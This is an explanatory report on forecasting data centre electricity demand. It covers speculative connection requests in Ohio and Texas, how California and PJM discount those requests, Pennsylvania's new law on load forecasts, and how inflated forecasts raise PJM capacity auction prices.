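The president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members fear paying for unnecessary lines, told The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) that the 30 GW was a claim for the media and that AEP had never used it as a planning forecast. The presentation to PJM supports his second point, since it included 11.1 GW for projects that had paid for a study, not 30 or 38 GW. If AEP replaces that figure with the 5.6 GW of signed contracts, its forecast will fall by about 5.5 GW, whereas the queue shrank by more than 24 GW.

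The tariff also does not cover most of the data centre load that AEP Ohio has under contract. The company signed contracts for 12,219 MW of the 17,861 MW total, or 68%, before the tariff began, and those customers are exempt for now. The total is 1.7 to 2.2 times the recent peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers, so the company is still planning for very large growth even with a much shorter list, although some data centres under contract may never be built.

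### Texas has far more requests than it can use

In Texas, requests have grown faster than anyone could build the projects. ERCOT had 63 GW of large loads in its queue at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The queue had grown to more than 438 GW by June 2026 and more than 474 GW by August. Record demand on the Texas grid is 85.5 GW.

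Developers sometimes cancel their requests. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reports that cancellations in February and early March slightly reduced the total. New requests far exceeded these cancellations in the following months.

Very little of this load is running. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides, lists 9.0 GW with permission to connect and 3.9 GW observed in operation in March 2026. The site divides the 3.9 GW by a queue of 439 GW and describes the result, 0.9%, as a funnel from request to reality. That percentage is a poor measure of how many projects succeed, because most of the requests were less than 18 months old, which is too recent for even a serious developer to have finished.

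The gap between 9.0 and 3.9 GW is more informative, though it also mixes different cases. ERCOT measures an operating site by the highest load it has drawn. If a developer has permission for 300 MW and has so far used at most 120 MW, the other 180 MW could be delayed or could be capacity that the site will never need.

The Capgemini Research Institute cites forecasts that companies will add nearly 100 GW of data centre capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2030. Even if they built all of it in Texas, it would meet less than a quarter of the data centre requests there. Unless those forecasts are far too low, more than three quarters of the requested capacity will be built after 2030 or not at all. Some developers asked for later dates, but in November 2025 data centres that wanted to connect by 2030 made up about 77% of the load in the Texas queue.

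The figures from Ohio and Texas are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 19%, at least when measured in megawatts. Both states have attracted exceptional numbers of requests, so their figures don't give a worldwide rate either. A utility in a quiet area may well see four out of five projects succeed. But a utility in a popular area that discounts its requests by only 19% will probably forecast several times the load it ends up serving.

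The survey includes European executives' opinions but no recorded outcomes for Europe. Their average estimate of the failure rate was close to the global average. According to the Capgemini Research Institute, 79% of the European executives are frustrated by lengthy connection studies, compared with 76% of all electricity executives surveyed. European developers therefore have a similar reason to apply early and in several places, but these answers can't show how many do.

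### How utilities screen requests

Only 43% of the surveyed electricity executives reported a clear screening process. The available tools catch different kinds of doubtful request.

Study fees and proof of land screen out developers who have little more than an idea, but they do much less to prevent duplicate requests for the same project. An option, which is a right to buy land later, satisfies AEP Ohio's land requirement, so a developer can hold options in four places and pay four fees for one project.

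Minimum payments are more effective against duplicates and oversized requests. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a customer with a 500 MW contract pays each month for at least 85% of that capacity, or 425 MW, even if it uses nothing. A developer who signed four such contracts for one project would owe payments on 1,700 MW while using at most 500 MW. A developer who contracted for 500 MW but needed only 300 MW would pay for 125 MW of unused capacity. The minimum is lower for smaller customers, at about 60% of the contract for a site just above 25 MW and 77% at 75 MW, and reaches 85% at about 117 MW.

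The company also gives new sites time to build up to their full capacity. The contracted amount can start at 50% of that capacity in the first year and rise over four years, then stays at the full amount for eight years. Five years into that period, a customer may leave by paying three years of minimum charges. A customer who needs less than expected can ask to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but both must declare that no money has changed hands for the capacity itself. This prevents developers from signing up for power to resell it at a profit.

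AEP Ohio's construction agreement requires a developer that cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, to repay all of the company's building costs. This discourages careless promises about dates, but it also penalises developers whose turbines or transformers arrive late through no fault of their own.

Texas has tried to deal with duplicate requests through Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that makes developers of large sites tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request that would lead them to change, delay or withdraw their current one. According to the Compute Law Blog, the law applies to sites of 75 MW or more, and the state regulator may lower that threshold. In the example above, the disclosure would give each utility the missing number, k. But utilities would have difficulty checking the answers, because applications are often confidential and a developer can set up a separate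 company for each site. The queue has more than doubled since November 2025, but that is a poor test of the law because the regulator first had to write the detailed rules.

### Choosing projects by readiness

ERCOT is also replacing its studies of individual projects with batch studies. It examines all eligible projects together and divides the capacity that the transmission grid can support among them. A project's progress counts for more than the date of its first request. Projects with finished studies can keep the capacity already allotted to them, less advanced ones compete for what remains, and the rest wait for a later batch.

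Developers submitted requests for about 205 GW for the first group, called Batch Zero, according to a lawyer at Bracewell (2026). That is less than half of all requests in the queue but 2.4 times the state's record demand. Some of the projects left out are too new to have completed the required studies, so being left out does not necessarily mean a project is speculative.

ERCOT plans to tell developers in spring 2027 how much power each can have. They must prove control of their site and provide financial security only afterwards, by about June. This order is fair to developers, who can hardly commit money before they know how much power they will get. But speculative projects stay in the study until that deadline, and they can reduce the share offered to serious ones. AEP Ohio has the same problem on a smaller scale, and it responds by offering to move projects forward when others ahead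 of them don't sign.

On 3 August 2026, before Batch Zero had produced any results, the state's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of all data centres in the connection process and barred them from moving forward until it is complete. According to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026), ERCOT planned to question more than 400 data centres and aimed to finish by December. On 3 September, four weeks later than planned, ERCOT announced provisional decisions on which projects qualify in *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Some of these decisions depend on the developer passing verification.

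An audit can find projects that don't meet the rules, but it also delays those that do. The Data Center Coalition nevertheless told Argus Media that it supports the review if it helps distinguish legitimate projects from speculative ones, and it urged officials to move quickly. Its members would benefit from effective screening because speculative requests delay their own.

### Who can afford the deposit?

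Strict financial terms may remove small developers as well as speculative ones. A customer of AEP Ohio normally has to provide collateral worth half of all its minimum charges for the full contract. Assume a charge of $5 per kilowatt per month and a 500 MW site that takes its full capacity from the start, which makes the contract eight years long. The minimum charges are then

425,000 kW × $5 × 12 months × 8 years = $204 million,

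and the collateral is $102 million.

The largest technology companies can easily avoid posting collateral, because AEP Ohio waives it for customers with high credit ratings and cash of more than ten times the required amount, or $1.02 billion in this example. A new developer with an equally good site has to provide $102 million in collateral years before it earns anything. If the deposit stops that developer, the queue loses a real project and gets shorter without becoming more accurate.

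The waiver makes sense because a rich company is more likely to pay what it owes. A small developer can also qualify if a financial sponsor signs the contract with it. That helps developers who already have a sponsor, but not those who need a power agreement to attract one.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the tariff and proposed an alternative, according to the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). New Project Media reports that technology companies and the Data Center Coalition wanted shorter contracts and more flexible terms for the first years. The Consumers' Counsel argues that their version would have shifted more costs to households, but the office had signed the rival settlement that the regulator adopted.

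The list of signatories published by the Ohio regulator, PUCO (2025), shows that manufacturers joined the technology companies' side. They object to a utility singling out one industry for special terms and have asked which type of business will be next. After the regulator rejected their appeal, the dispute went to the Ohio Supreme Court, where the consumer advocate filed its defence of the tariff in March 2026 (Scioto Post, *Battle at the Supreme Court*, 2026).

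## How planners forecast data centre demand years ahead

Forecasters in California and at PJM combine a statistical model of ordinary demand with a separate estimate for large projects. Few grids have served customers this large before, so planners can't simply extend past growth. Nor can they treat the total of their connection requests as a forecast, because developers will never build many of the projects.

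### Why the usual models miss very large customers

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Electricity Load Forecast Accountability Annual Report* (2026) describes how PJM forecasts electricity demand. For each zone, PJM uses past hourly load to estimate how demand depends on the weather, the calendar, economic activity, and the number and efficiency of appliances. It then calculates each future year's load under the weather of several past years. The median result is the base forecast, and the 10th and 90th percentiles give a range for mild and extreme weather.

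Forecasting from past load, population and income works for homes and shops because there are millions of them and their demand changes slowly. A new data centre has no past load, and most of its users may live in other states, so local population and income are poor guides to its demand. It is also large compared with ordinary growth. If a utility's 5 GW peak grows by 1% a year, that adds about 50 MW annually, so one 500 MW campus equals about ten years of growth.

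PPL Electric, a Pennsylvania utility with a summer peak of 7.5 GW, told state regulators in April 2025 that it had advanced-stage requests for more than 9 GW. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *New Pennsylvania Law Aims to Protect Ratepayers from Speculative Data Center Demand*, PPL expected its demand to grow by more than 200% in nine years, while the next-highest growth forecast in the state was 11%. Differences in weather or household income between neighbouring areas couldn't produce such a gap.

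Nearly all of the growth in PJM's forecast for the next ten years depends on a list of large projects. The forecast's weather range doesn't cover the risk that developers build fewer or more of them than expected.

### From requests to megawatts

For the large projects, a planner can estimate the load in the system's peak hour in year t as

load(t) = sum over all projects of P × p × b(t) × u × c.

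- P is the power the developer requested, in megawatts.
- p is the chance that the developer completes the project in this utility's area.
- b(t) is the share of the site in operation by year t, if the developer completes it.
- u is the finished site's own highest load, as a share of the power requested.
- c is the site's load in the system's peak hour, as a share of its own highest load.

For example, a 300 MW request might have a 50% chance of completion. If built, 60% of the site would be running by the forecast year, the finished site would use 70% of the requested power, and its load in the peak hour would be 90% of its maximum. The request would then count for 300 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 57 MW in the forecast.

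The hardest factor to estimate is whether a proposed data centre will be completed, because utilities have few finished projects to learn from. Power plants offer a rough comparison. Xie and colleagues write that developers have historically completed less than a quarter of the wind, solar and storage projects in US connection queues. Like data centre developers, these developers also enter several queues at once.

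The last factor, c, matters less for data centres than for most customers. Homes and factories peak at different times, so their combined peak can be far below the sum of their separate peaks. Data centres run almost evenly day and night, so they add nearly their full load to the system's peak whenever it occurs. In metered data from California, their average load was about 85–90% of their annual maximum.

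The formula leaves out two sources of demand. None of its factors goes above 100%, so it can't account for a project that grows. Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 GW in December 2024 and expanded the plan to 5 GW in 2026. The formula also covers only projects the utility knows about. This is a serious gap in a ten-year forecast, because many of the sites operating by then may belong to developers who haven't applied yet.

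### When projects succeed or fail together

Suppose a utility has ten requests for 300 MW each. If each request has a 50% chance of completion and every completed site uses its full 300 MW, the expected load is 10 × 300 × 0.5 = 1,500 MW.

A planner also needs to know how far the result could be from 1,500 MW. Each project adds either 0 or 300 MW, so its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 150 MW. If every pair of projects has the correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

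10 × 150 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10) MW.

This is the same averaging rule that applies to the power swings of servers in a cluster.

| Correlation between projects | Standard deviation (MW) | Average plus or minus one standard deviation (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 474 | 1,026 to 1,974 |
| 0.3 | 912 | 588 to 2,412 |
| 1 (all succeed or all fail) | 1,500 | 0 to 3,000 |

If the projects are independent, there is an 89% chance that developers complete between three and seven of them. If they all succeed or fail together, their demand will be either 0 or 3,000 MW, not the 1,500 MW the utility forecast.

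Having more projects reduces uncertainty much less when the projects are correlated. With 100 requests for 30 MW each, the standard deviation falls from 474 to 150 MW if the projects are independent, but only from 912 to 831 MW if their correlation is 0.3.

A correlation of this size doesn't require an extreme assumption. If AI investment is equally likely to boom or slump, and each project has an 80% chance of completion in a boom and 20% in a slump, the average chance is still 50%, but the correlation between project completions is 0.36.

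Investment is probably the strongest shared cause of change across data centre projects. *Powering the Digital Economy*, Kauf's 2026 presentation for the IEA, reports that capital spending by five technology companies exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. If two of the five cut their budgets, projects in many states could stop in the same quarter. A shortage of memory or of advanced packaging, the step that joins chips together, also delays sites everywhere. More efficient chips or software can change the power needs of every new site at once. Policy can also affect many projects together, as the Texas governor's audit did.

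Planners can include shared causes in a *Monte Carlo* simulation. A computer randomly draws whether each project succeeds, how large it is and when it opens, then adds up the load. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the load exceeds any given level. Georgia Power, the largest utility in Georgia, uses this kind of simulation to forecast demand from large customers. If the simulation draws each project's outcome separately, the standard deviation for the ten requests will be about 470 MW, however closely the outcomes are linked in reality. To get the wider range, the simulation has to draw the boom or slump first, then draw each project's outcome based on it.

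### How California counts its requests

The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) gives enough detail to reproduce the state's forecast. In December 2025, seven utilities reported requests for 23,278 MW. The Commission, the state's energy planning agency, assigns each a chance of completion according to how far it has got:

| Status of request | Requested power (MW) | Chance in the statewide planning forecast | Chance in the local reliability forecast |
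|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 5,086 | 70% | 100% |
| Active application | 9,587 | 33% | 50% |
| Inquiry | 8,604 | 0% | 10% |

Requests to Silicon Valley Power, the city utility of Santa Clara, are an exception. The Commission counts all 1,038 MW of them at 100% because new projects there usually replace any that drop out. It then assumes that finished sites everywhere will use 67% of the requested power. Leaving Silicon Valley Power's requests out of the other two groups, the planning forecast for new load is

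(4,442 × 0.70 + 9,391 × 0.33 + 1,038) × 0.67 = 4,855 MW by 2040,

which is 21% of the power requested. The local reliability forecast is 7,381 MW, or 32%. California uses the higher forecast to plan local lines, since spare capacity in another part of the state can't help a neighbourhood whose only substation is full.

Before the 67% adjustment, these forecasts assume that developers will complete 31% and 47% of the requested megawatts. Capgemini's respondents implied a success rate of about 81% by number of requests. California's percentages are also judgements, based on what utilities told the Commission about past projects, but they are much closer to the outcomes in Ohio.

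The 67% figure is also based on evidence from Silicon Valley Power, and is the top of the range the utility has observed at its data centres. The California Energy Commission warns that AI sites may behave differently. If new sites used 80% of their requested power instead of 67%, the planning forecast would rise by 942 MW to 5,797 MW, even with the same number of projects.

The exception for Silicon Valley Power may fail in a general slump, when it matters most. Another project can replace a failed one while many companies are waiting for power, but in a slump the replacements may disappear too.

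The Commission spreads a site's growth evenly over seven years if the utility has no credible schedule for it. It also corrects implausible opening dates. Some developers without a signed agreement gave 2025, and the Commission changed the year to 2028.

Most of the forecast growth comes before the mid-2030s, and then demand levels off. The Commission says this is because the forecast covers only known requests. The flat line after 2035 therefore doesn't mean the Commission expects companies to stop building data centres.

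### PJM's and Texas's adjustments

Each year, PJM asks its utilities to report large changes in load that its statistical model would miss. It counts a project as *firm* if the project has a binding commitment, such as a contract for electric service. Only firm projects affect PJM's capacity auctions, in which it buys generating capacity in advance.

In its forecast published in 2026, PJM counted non-firm projects at 0% before 2030 and 50% after that, unless the utility could justify a different figure. For both firm and non-firm projects, it normally assumed that a site would use 70% of its requested power and take three years to reach that level.

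Duquesne Light, the utility in Pittsburgh, shows how much these rules can change a request. It had eight applications for more than 3 GW in total but submitted only the most advanced one, for 250 MW. PJM counted that project as 46 MW in 2030, 75 MW in 2031 and 87 MW (250 × 0.7 × 0.5) from 2032 onwards.

Pennsylvania's utilities submitted a total of 15,619 MW of additional peak load for 2030, and PJM cut it by 61%, to 6,123 MW. The reduced figure is still about 20% of the utilities' 2024 peaks, which totalled 30,323 MW.

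PJM expects a summer peak of 183,009 MW across its region in 2030. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission calculates growth of 12.7% from the actual 2025 peak of 162,400 MW. But an actual peak reflects that summer's weather, whereas the forecast assumes typical weather. Measured from PJM's forecast of 156,375 MW for 2026, the growth is 17%.

The regulator also estimates that firm large loads alone will add about 30,000 MW to PJM's demand by 2030. That is more than the 26,634 MW increase in total demand, so PJM either expects other demand to fall slightly or uses a different starting point for each figure. PJM's demand would still grow rapidly if every non-firm project were excluded.

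In its 2025 forecast, the Texas grid operator ERCOT counted data centres at 49.8% of their requested power, based on what earlier sites had drawn, and assumed new large loads would start 180 days later than planned.

The factors planners choose can affect a forecast as much as the list of projects. For the same 1,000 MW site with a signed contract, California's planning forecast eventually includes 469 MW and PJM's includes 700 MW. Three years after the site opens, PJM's forecast includes the full 700 MW, but California's includes only about 200 MW because it assumes slower growth.

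Individual utilities also differ in how much of the requested power they assume sites will use. PPL assumes 80% because its customers have to pay for at least that much. FirstEnergy, another utility in Pennsylvania, assumes 90%. PPL's reasoning is questionable, since customers can pay the minimum without using that much power.

### Projections for 2030

International forecasters usually start with sales of computing equipment rather than local requests, which avoids counting one project in several queues. In its 2025 report, the IEA forecast that the world's data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, and Kauf says the agency's current outlook is still close to that. Gartner forecasts more than 1,200 TWh.

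Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed 176 TWh in 2023 and projected that they would consume 325–580 TWh in 2028, according to Mughees and colleagues. The Capgemini Research Institute cites a US Department of Energy forecast of 20 GW of new data centre load by 2030.

| Forecaster | Area and year | Projection | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, 2030 | About 945 TWh | Yearly consumption of AI and conventional data centres |
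| Gartner | World, 2030 | Over 1,200 TWh | Yearly consumption of servers, cooling and other equipment |
| Gartner | World, 2030 | 290 GW | Power demand |
| Berkeley Lab | United States, 2028 | 325–580 TWh | Yearly consumption of data centres |
| US Department of Energy | United States, 2030 | 20 GW | New data centre load only |

Gartner's forecast for 2030 is at least 255 TWh higher than the IEA's, equal to a constant load of 29 GW. Gartner starts from a lower estimate for 2025, so the difference comes entirely from growth. The IEA's figures imply growth of about 14% a year from 2025 to 2030, and Gartner's imply 22%. The IEA limits its forecast partly because of shortages of turbines, transformers and chip components. Gartner also expects grid supply to fall short of what new data centres need, so its forecast may be closer to what companies want to connect than to what they can.

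Gartner's 290 GW is also hard to reconcile with the forecasts of new construction that Capgemini cites. Adding nearly 100 GW to the world's 114 GW of data centre capacity gives about 214 GW in 2030, which is 76 GW less than the demand Gartner forecasts. Leaving cooling out of the capacity figure does not seem to explain the gap, because Gartner's figure for 2025 should then also be higher than capacity, and it is 10 GW lower.

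Regional forecasts can exceed national ones. The West Virginia Legislature's *Electric Load Forecast Accountability Act*, a bill similar to Pennsylvania's law, cites an earlier PJM projection that data centres would add 30 GW of demand by 2030. PJM covers only part of the country, yet its projection is one and a half times the Energy Department's national figure. Unless the department's forecast is far too low, some of the projects on the utilities' lists won't open by 2030.

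Xie and colleagues compared US projections for 2030 and found a spread of several hundred terawatt-hours. They point out that this spread is not a confidence interval. Forecasters can share a wrong assumption, so actual demand may fall outside all of their ranges.

### How efficiency can lower or raise demand

Electricity use equals the number of computing tasks multiplied by the energy per task. Suppose new chips halve the energy and cost of each task. Total electricity use then falls by 25% if people run one and a half times as many tasks, stays the same if they run twice as many, and rises by 50% if they run three times as many. Economists call the last case the *Jevons paradox*, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient.

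Savings on electricity bills alone would probably not cause such growth. If electricity is 10% of a task's cost, halving the electricity used makes the task only 5% cheaper. Better chips have a larger effect because they also do more work for their purchase price, and software improvements let existing chips serve more users.

During the 2010s, data centre efficiency improved almost as fast as use grew. The Capgemini Research Institute notes that data centres used only about 200 TWh in 2018, even though their workloads had more than doubled and internet traffic had tripled. AI has since made use grow faster than efficiency, and the electricity use of AI servers is rising fast despite large improvements in chips.

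Kauf argues that the growth in the IEA's outlook depends on new uses such as AI agents, which need far more energy per request than simple text questions. Answering those questions takes very little power, and the efficiency of AI models and hardware is improving faster than that of any energy technology in history. The electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. If agents prove less popular than investors expect, or much more efficient, demand could fall well short of the projections.

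More efficient chips may affect electricity demand at a single site differently from demand worldwide. A company with a 100 MW grid connection can install more of these chips until it uses the full 100 MW again. Mughees and colleagues likewise caution that using less energy per token, the small piece of text a model processes, doesn't necessarily reduce peak demand. Where power is scarcer than chips, local planners shouldn't assume that better chips will free up capacity.

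### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that the digital economy could use half of the grid's electricity within ten years. Researchers at Berkeley Lab counted the country's office and network equipment and found that all of it together used only about 3%. Ten years later, data centres used around 2% of US electricity. Huber and Mills were right that internet use would grow enormously, but they overestimated the power each device drew and didn't foresee how much efficiency would improve.

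That episode justifies checking estimates of current use, but it is a weak reason to dismiss forecasts of growth, because utilities now meter sites that draw hundreds of megawatts.

Forecasters have recently tended to raise their projections. Xie and colleagues compare McKinsey's forecasts of US data centre capacity from March, September and December 2024, each of which was higher than the last. Gartner raised its projection for 2030 from 980 TWh, the figure Capgemini cites, to more than 1,200 TWh, although its estimate for 2025 hardly changed. California's planning forecast for 2040 rose by about 1,300 MW in one year to roughly 5,800 MW, including existing sites, partly because the Commission changed its method.

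Utilities' lists of likely projects have sometimes shrunk, as in Ohio. Companies may build more data centres than forecasters expected and still abandon most of their requests.

Few recent forecasts are old enough to check. The IEA's 2025 outlook forecast that data centre demand would grow by an average of nearly 15% a year from 2024 to 2030. Demand grew 17% in 2025, in line with that forecast, but one year is a weak test of a six-year forecast. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission concludes that there is too little data to judge forecasts even for firm data centre load. PJM began to show the effect of data centres separately only in 2023, and the commission wants several years of forecasts and actual load for the same customers.

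A company that needs power may have an incentive to forecast high demand. According to the Capgemini Research Institute, the AI developer Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that the United States would need 50 GW of new capacity by 2027 to train the latest models. Gartner expects AI servers worldwide to use 258 TWh for training and inference in 2027, an average of 29 GW before cooling. Anthropic's estimate for training in one country therefore looks too high for that date, even though capacity has to exceed average load.

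### Projects that arrive late

A forecast can correctly predict what developers will build and still be badly wrong for a particular year. At the end of 2024, Exelon, a Chicago company which owns utilities in several states, had 16 GW of "high probability" data centre projects. The developers had paid deposits, and engineering work had begun. Utility Dive reports that Exelon expected about 10% of this load to be online by 2028, a third by 2030 and three quarters by 2034.

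Exelon expects a third of the 16 GW, or 5.3 GW, by 2030. If every project opened one year late and load grew evenly between the forecast dates, the 2030 load would be only about 3.5 GW. Exelon would have overestimated it by more than 50%, even with no cancellations. The same delay would reduce the 2034 load from 12 GW to 10.3 GW, a much smaller error in percentage terms.

In September 2025, Exelon (2025) told PJM that it had 20 GW of highly probable requests for power and had excluded another 45 GW as less certain. It expected the 20 GW to produce about 6 GW of demand in 2030 and 14 GW in 2040. The 2040 figure reflects Exelon's assumption that a site uses 70% of the power it requests.

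Ten months later, Exelon cut its high-probability list from about 18 GW to 11 GW. Howland (2026) reports in *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%* that the company's chief financial officer said transmission service agreements had helped to remove speculative projects. If Exelon still assumes 70% use, it expects the remaining projects to draw 7.7 GW eventually. Projects with deposits were evidently less likely to go ahead than the label "high probability" implied. Some of the lost projects may come back, because a developer who refuses a contract this year could still sign one later.

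Construction delays also make demand harder to forecast. The Capgemini Research Institute cites a Bloomberg report that companies are expected to delay or cancel nearly half of the US data centre projects planned for 2026, largely because transformers, switchgear and batteries are scarce. According to an analysis it also cites, local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects over two years.

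Planners can't convert either figure directly into megawatts. The Bloomberg figure counts projects of any size, and both combine delays with cancellations, which have opposite implications for a planner deciding whether to finish a substation. Still, the figures suggest that late projects are common enough to include in the base forecast. Equipment shortages also delay many sites at once, so a utility can't count on early projects to make up for late ones.

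### Pennsylvania's law on load forecasts

PJM's forecasts affect what customers pay for capacity, so state governments have begun to check the numbers that utilities submit. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed Act 45 on 12 November 2025. The act includes parts of an earlier bill, the Load Forecast Accountability Act, according to The Center Square's *New Jersey, Pennsylvania retool power load forecasting oversight*.

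The law requires the Public Utility Commission to examine the utilities' data, methods and assumptions. The Commission must also audit individual large requests, work with PJM and other states to prevent double counting, and report every year by 30 June. It can see confidential contracts, so it no longer has to rely on a utility's word that a customer has made a commitment.

The first review came too late to change the forecast that PJM published in 2026. PJM presented its adjustments on 24 November 2025, but the regulator didn't request the utilities' data until 15 December. In future, the regulator plans to meet utilities in July or August, before they send their forecasts to PJM.

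In its first report, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission found no double counting of firm large customers within the state. Duplicates are least likely in this group, because a developer is unlikely to sign binding contracts with two utilities for one project. They are more likely among requests without contracts and across state borders. PJM has proposed that utilities ask these customers about duplicate requests and report how many megawatts are involved. If a utility can't provide the numbers or a good explanation, PJM would remove the duplicates from its forecast.

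The regulator also found that utilities had no common rules for which projects to include, how fast sites grow or how much of their requested power they use. It wants to develop shared methods and suggests that utilities consider submitting only firm load. That would make forecasts for the next few years more reliable, but ten-year forecasts could be too low because few customers sign contracts that early. California therefore uses a higher forecast for local lines.

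Berkeley Lab tracks data centre construction and equipment shipments instead of utility requests. The regulator found that the Pennsylvania utilities' firm load figures for 2030 fall within the laboratory's range, which supports those figures.

Another Pennsylvania law, passed in July 2026, requires data centres to report their energy use to the state every year and PJM to give state regulators more insight into its forecasting, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law*. The annual reports could eventually let the regulator compare forecasts with actual use, which it could not do before. To check peak forecasts, however, it will also need each site's load during the grid's busiest hours.

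## The cost of forecasting too much or too little

Overestimating data centre load costs different people money than underestimating it, so customers, utilities and developers disagree about how cautious a planner should be.

### When the load never arrives

A plant or line becomes a *stranded asset* if the demand for it never comes and its owner can't recover the cost from the customers it was meant to serve. Suppose a utility with a million customers spends $500 million on a substation and lines for a new 1 GW campus, and financing, taxes, depreciation and upkeep cost 10% of that, or $50 million, each year. If the campus opens, it can pay this. If the developer cancels, the utility has to collect $50 a year from each of its existing customers, or its shareholders lose the money.

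State regulators decide who pays for a utility's investment. They generally let the utility charge customers if the investment was reasonable given what it knew at the time, and some also require the equipment to be in use. A line built for a customer with a signed contract is much easier to defend than one built after a phone enquiry. The Capgemini Research Institute warns that even when regulators refuse to let a utility charge customers for an investment, customers may eventually bear the loss, presumably because a financially weaker utility pays more to borrow.

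The loss from overbuilding may be partial or temporary. The owner of an idle power plant can sell its output elsewhere if the transmission lines have room, and in a popular area another data centre may take over an unused substation. Minimum payments like AEP Ohio's also shift some of the cost to the developer.

### When more load arrives than planned

If a forecast is too low, new customers may wait years for a connection, as in central Ohio. If the utility connects them anyway, its reserves shrink and it has to run expensive plants more often. In a severe shortage, operators disconnect neighbourhoods in turn to keep the whole grid from failing.

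According to Utility Dive's *Reliability*, NERC's long-term assessment, published in January 2026, forecasts that summer peak demand on the North American grid will rise 24% in ten years, mostly because of data centres. PJM expects much faster growth of 42%, from 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) for New Jersey's utility regulator.

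NERC assembles its assessment from forecasts by utilities and grid operators, so any double counting in them carries over, and the assessment isn't an independent check on them. NERC has also warned that delays in connecting data centres complicate demand forecasting. A late project leaves capacity idle at first, and a planner who then cuts the forecast may not have enough capacity when the project opens.

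The outlook also varies by region. At MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, Utility Dive reports that forecast additions of generation now exceed demand growth.

In Capgemini's survey, 84% of electricity executives called insufficient reserve margins a challenge, rising to 90% in Europe. Seventy percent said managing the risk of over-planning was a growing challenge, and 60% cited stranded assets from speculative projects. If all 612 executives answered each question, at least 54% see both thin reserves and over-planning as challenges. A utility can face both problems, since it can be short of capacity today and still build too much for 2032. The percentages don't show which mistake would cost more.

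### How PJM buys capacity in advance

PJM pays power plants to be available, in addition to what they earn from selling electricity. Lahvis and colleagues explain that these payments should keep existing plants open and encourage new ones when energy sales alone don't cover their costs. PJM sets the price in an auction:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve.
2. Plant owners offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. Customers who promise to cut their load when asked can also make offers.
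3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and keeps going until it has enough.
4. Every accepted plant receives the same price, which normally depends on the most expensive offer PJM needs.

The companies that supply homes and businesses pay for this capacity and pass the cost on to their customers. PJM normally holds the capacity auction about three years before the delivery year starts, but it held the July 2026 auction only 23 months before the June 2028 start.

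Because every plant gets the same price, a forecast can raise bills before any data centre opens. Suppose PJM needs 100,000 MW and can buy it at $100 per megawatt-day, or $3.65 billion a year. If a utility adds 2,000 MW to its forecast for projects that will never exist, and the extra plants charge $150 per megawatt-day, PJM pays that price for all 102,000 MW, or $5.58 billion a year. Only $110 million of the $1.93 billion increase goes to the extra plants. The rest goes to plants that would have been available anyway.

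PJM can sell surplus capacity in smaller auctions nearer the time, but often for less than it paid.

### Auction prices and the cap

The results below are from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows PJM's estimate of what the price in most of its region would have been without the cap that has applied since the 2026/27 auction.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total ($ billion) | Reserve margin | Estimated price without cap |
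|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% | – |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% | $554.72 |

Capacity for a household that draws 3 kW in peak hours would cost about $32 a year at the 2024/25 price and $356 at the latest price. Some suppliers don't pay the auction price because they own plants or have long-term contracts.

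Data centres explain only part of the jump in 2025/26. In that auction, PJM also changed how much capacity it credits to each type of plant, and Dominion's area, which had previously arranged its own capacity, joined the market.

In July 2026, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needed for its 20% reserve target. It aims for enough reserves that supply falls short on only one day in ten years. PJM writes that missing the target raises the risk of power cuts but doesn't necessarily lead to them.

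High prices brought in little new supply. New plants and upgrades to existing ones added only 525 MW, while the forecast for the delivery year rose by 1,375 MW, largely because of large customers. Developers can hardly respond to a price set 23 months ahead when a gas turbine takes around five years to arrive. Lahvis and colleagues add that a price guaranteed for only one year gives investors little security, and that uncertainty about data centre growth makes investing even less attractive. An unreliable forecast can therefore raise prices while discouraging investment in the new plants that higher prices are meant to fund.

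PJM estimates that without the cap, customers would have paid $13.3 billion more in the July auction for only 77 MW of additional capacity. This estimate covers only the short run, because it uses the offers that owners actually made and can't show whether a higher price would have attracted more.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that the cap saved $9.9 billion in the previous auction, which cost $16.4 billion. Utility Dive reports that the cost would have been 38% higher without the cap, but $9.9 billion is 60% of the actual cost. The 38% appears to be the saving as a share of what the auction would have cost without the cap.

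### How much of the price comes from data centres

The market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction, or 38%, to data centres, according to Utility Dive. Across the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them, or 46%.

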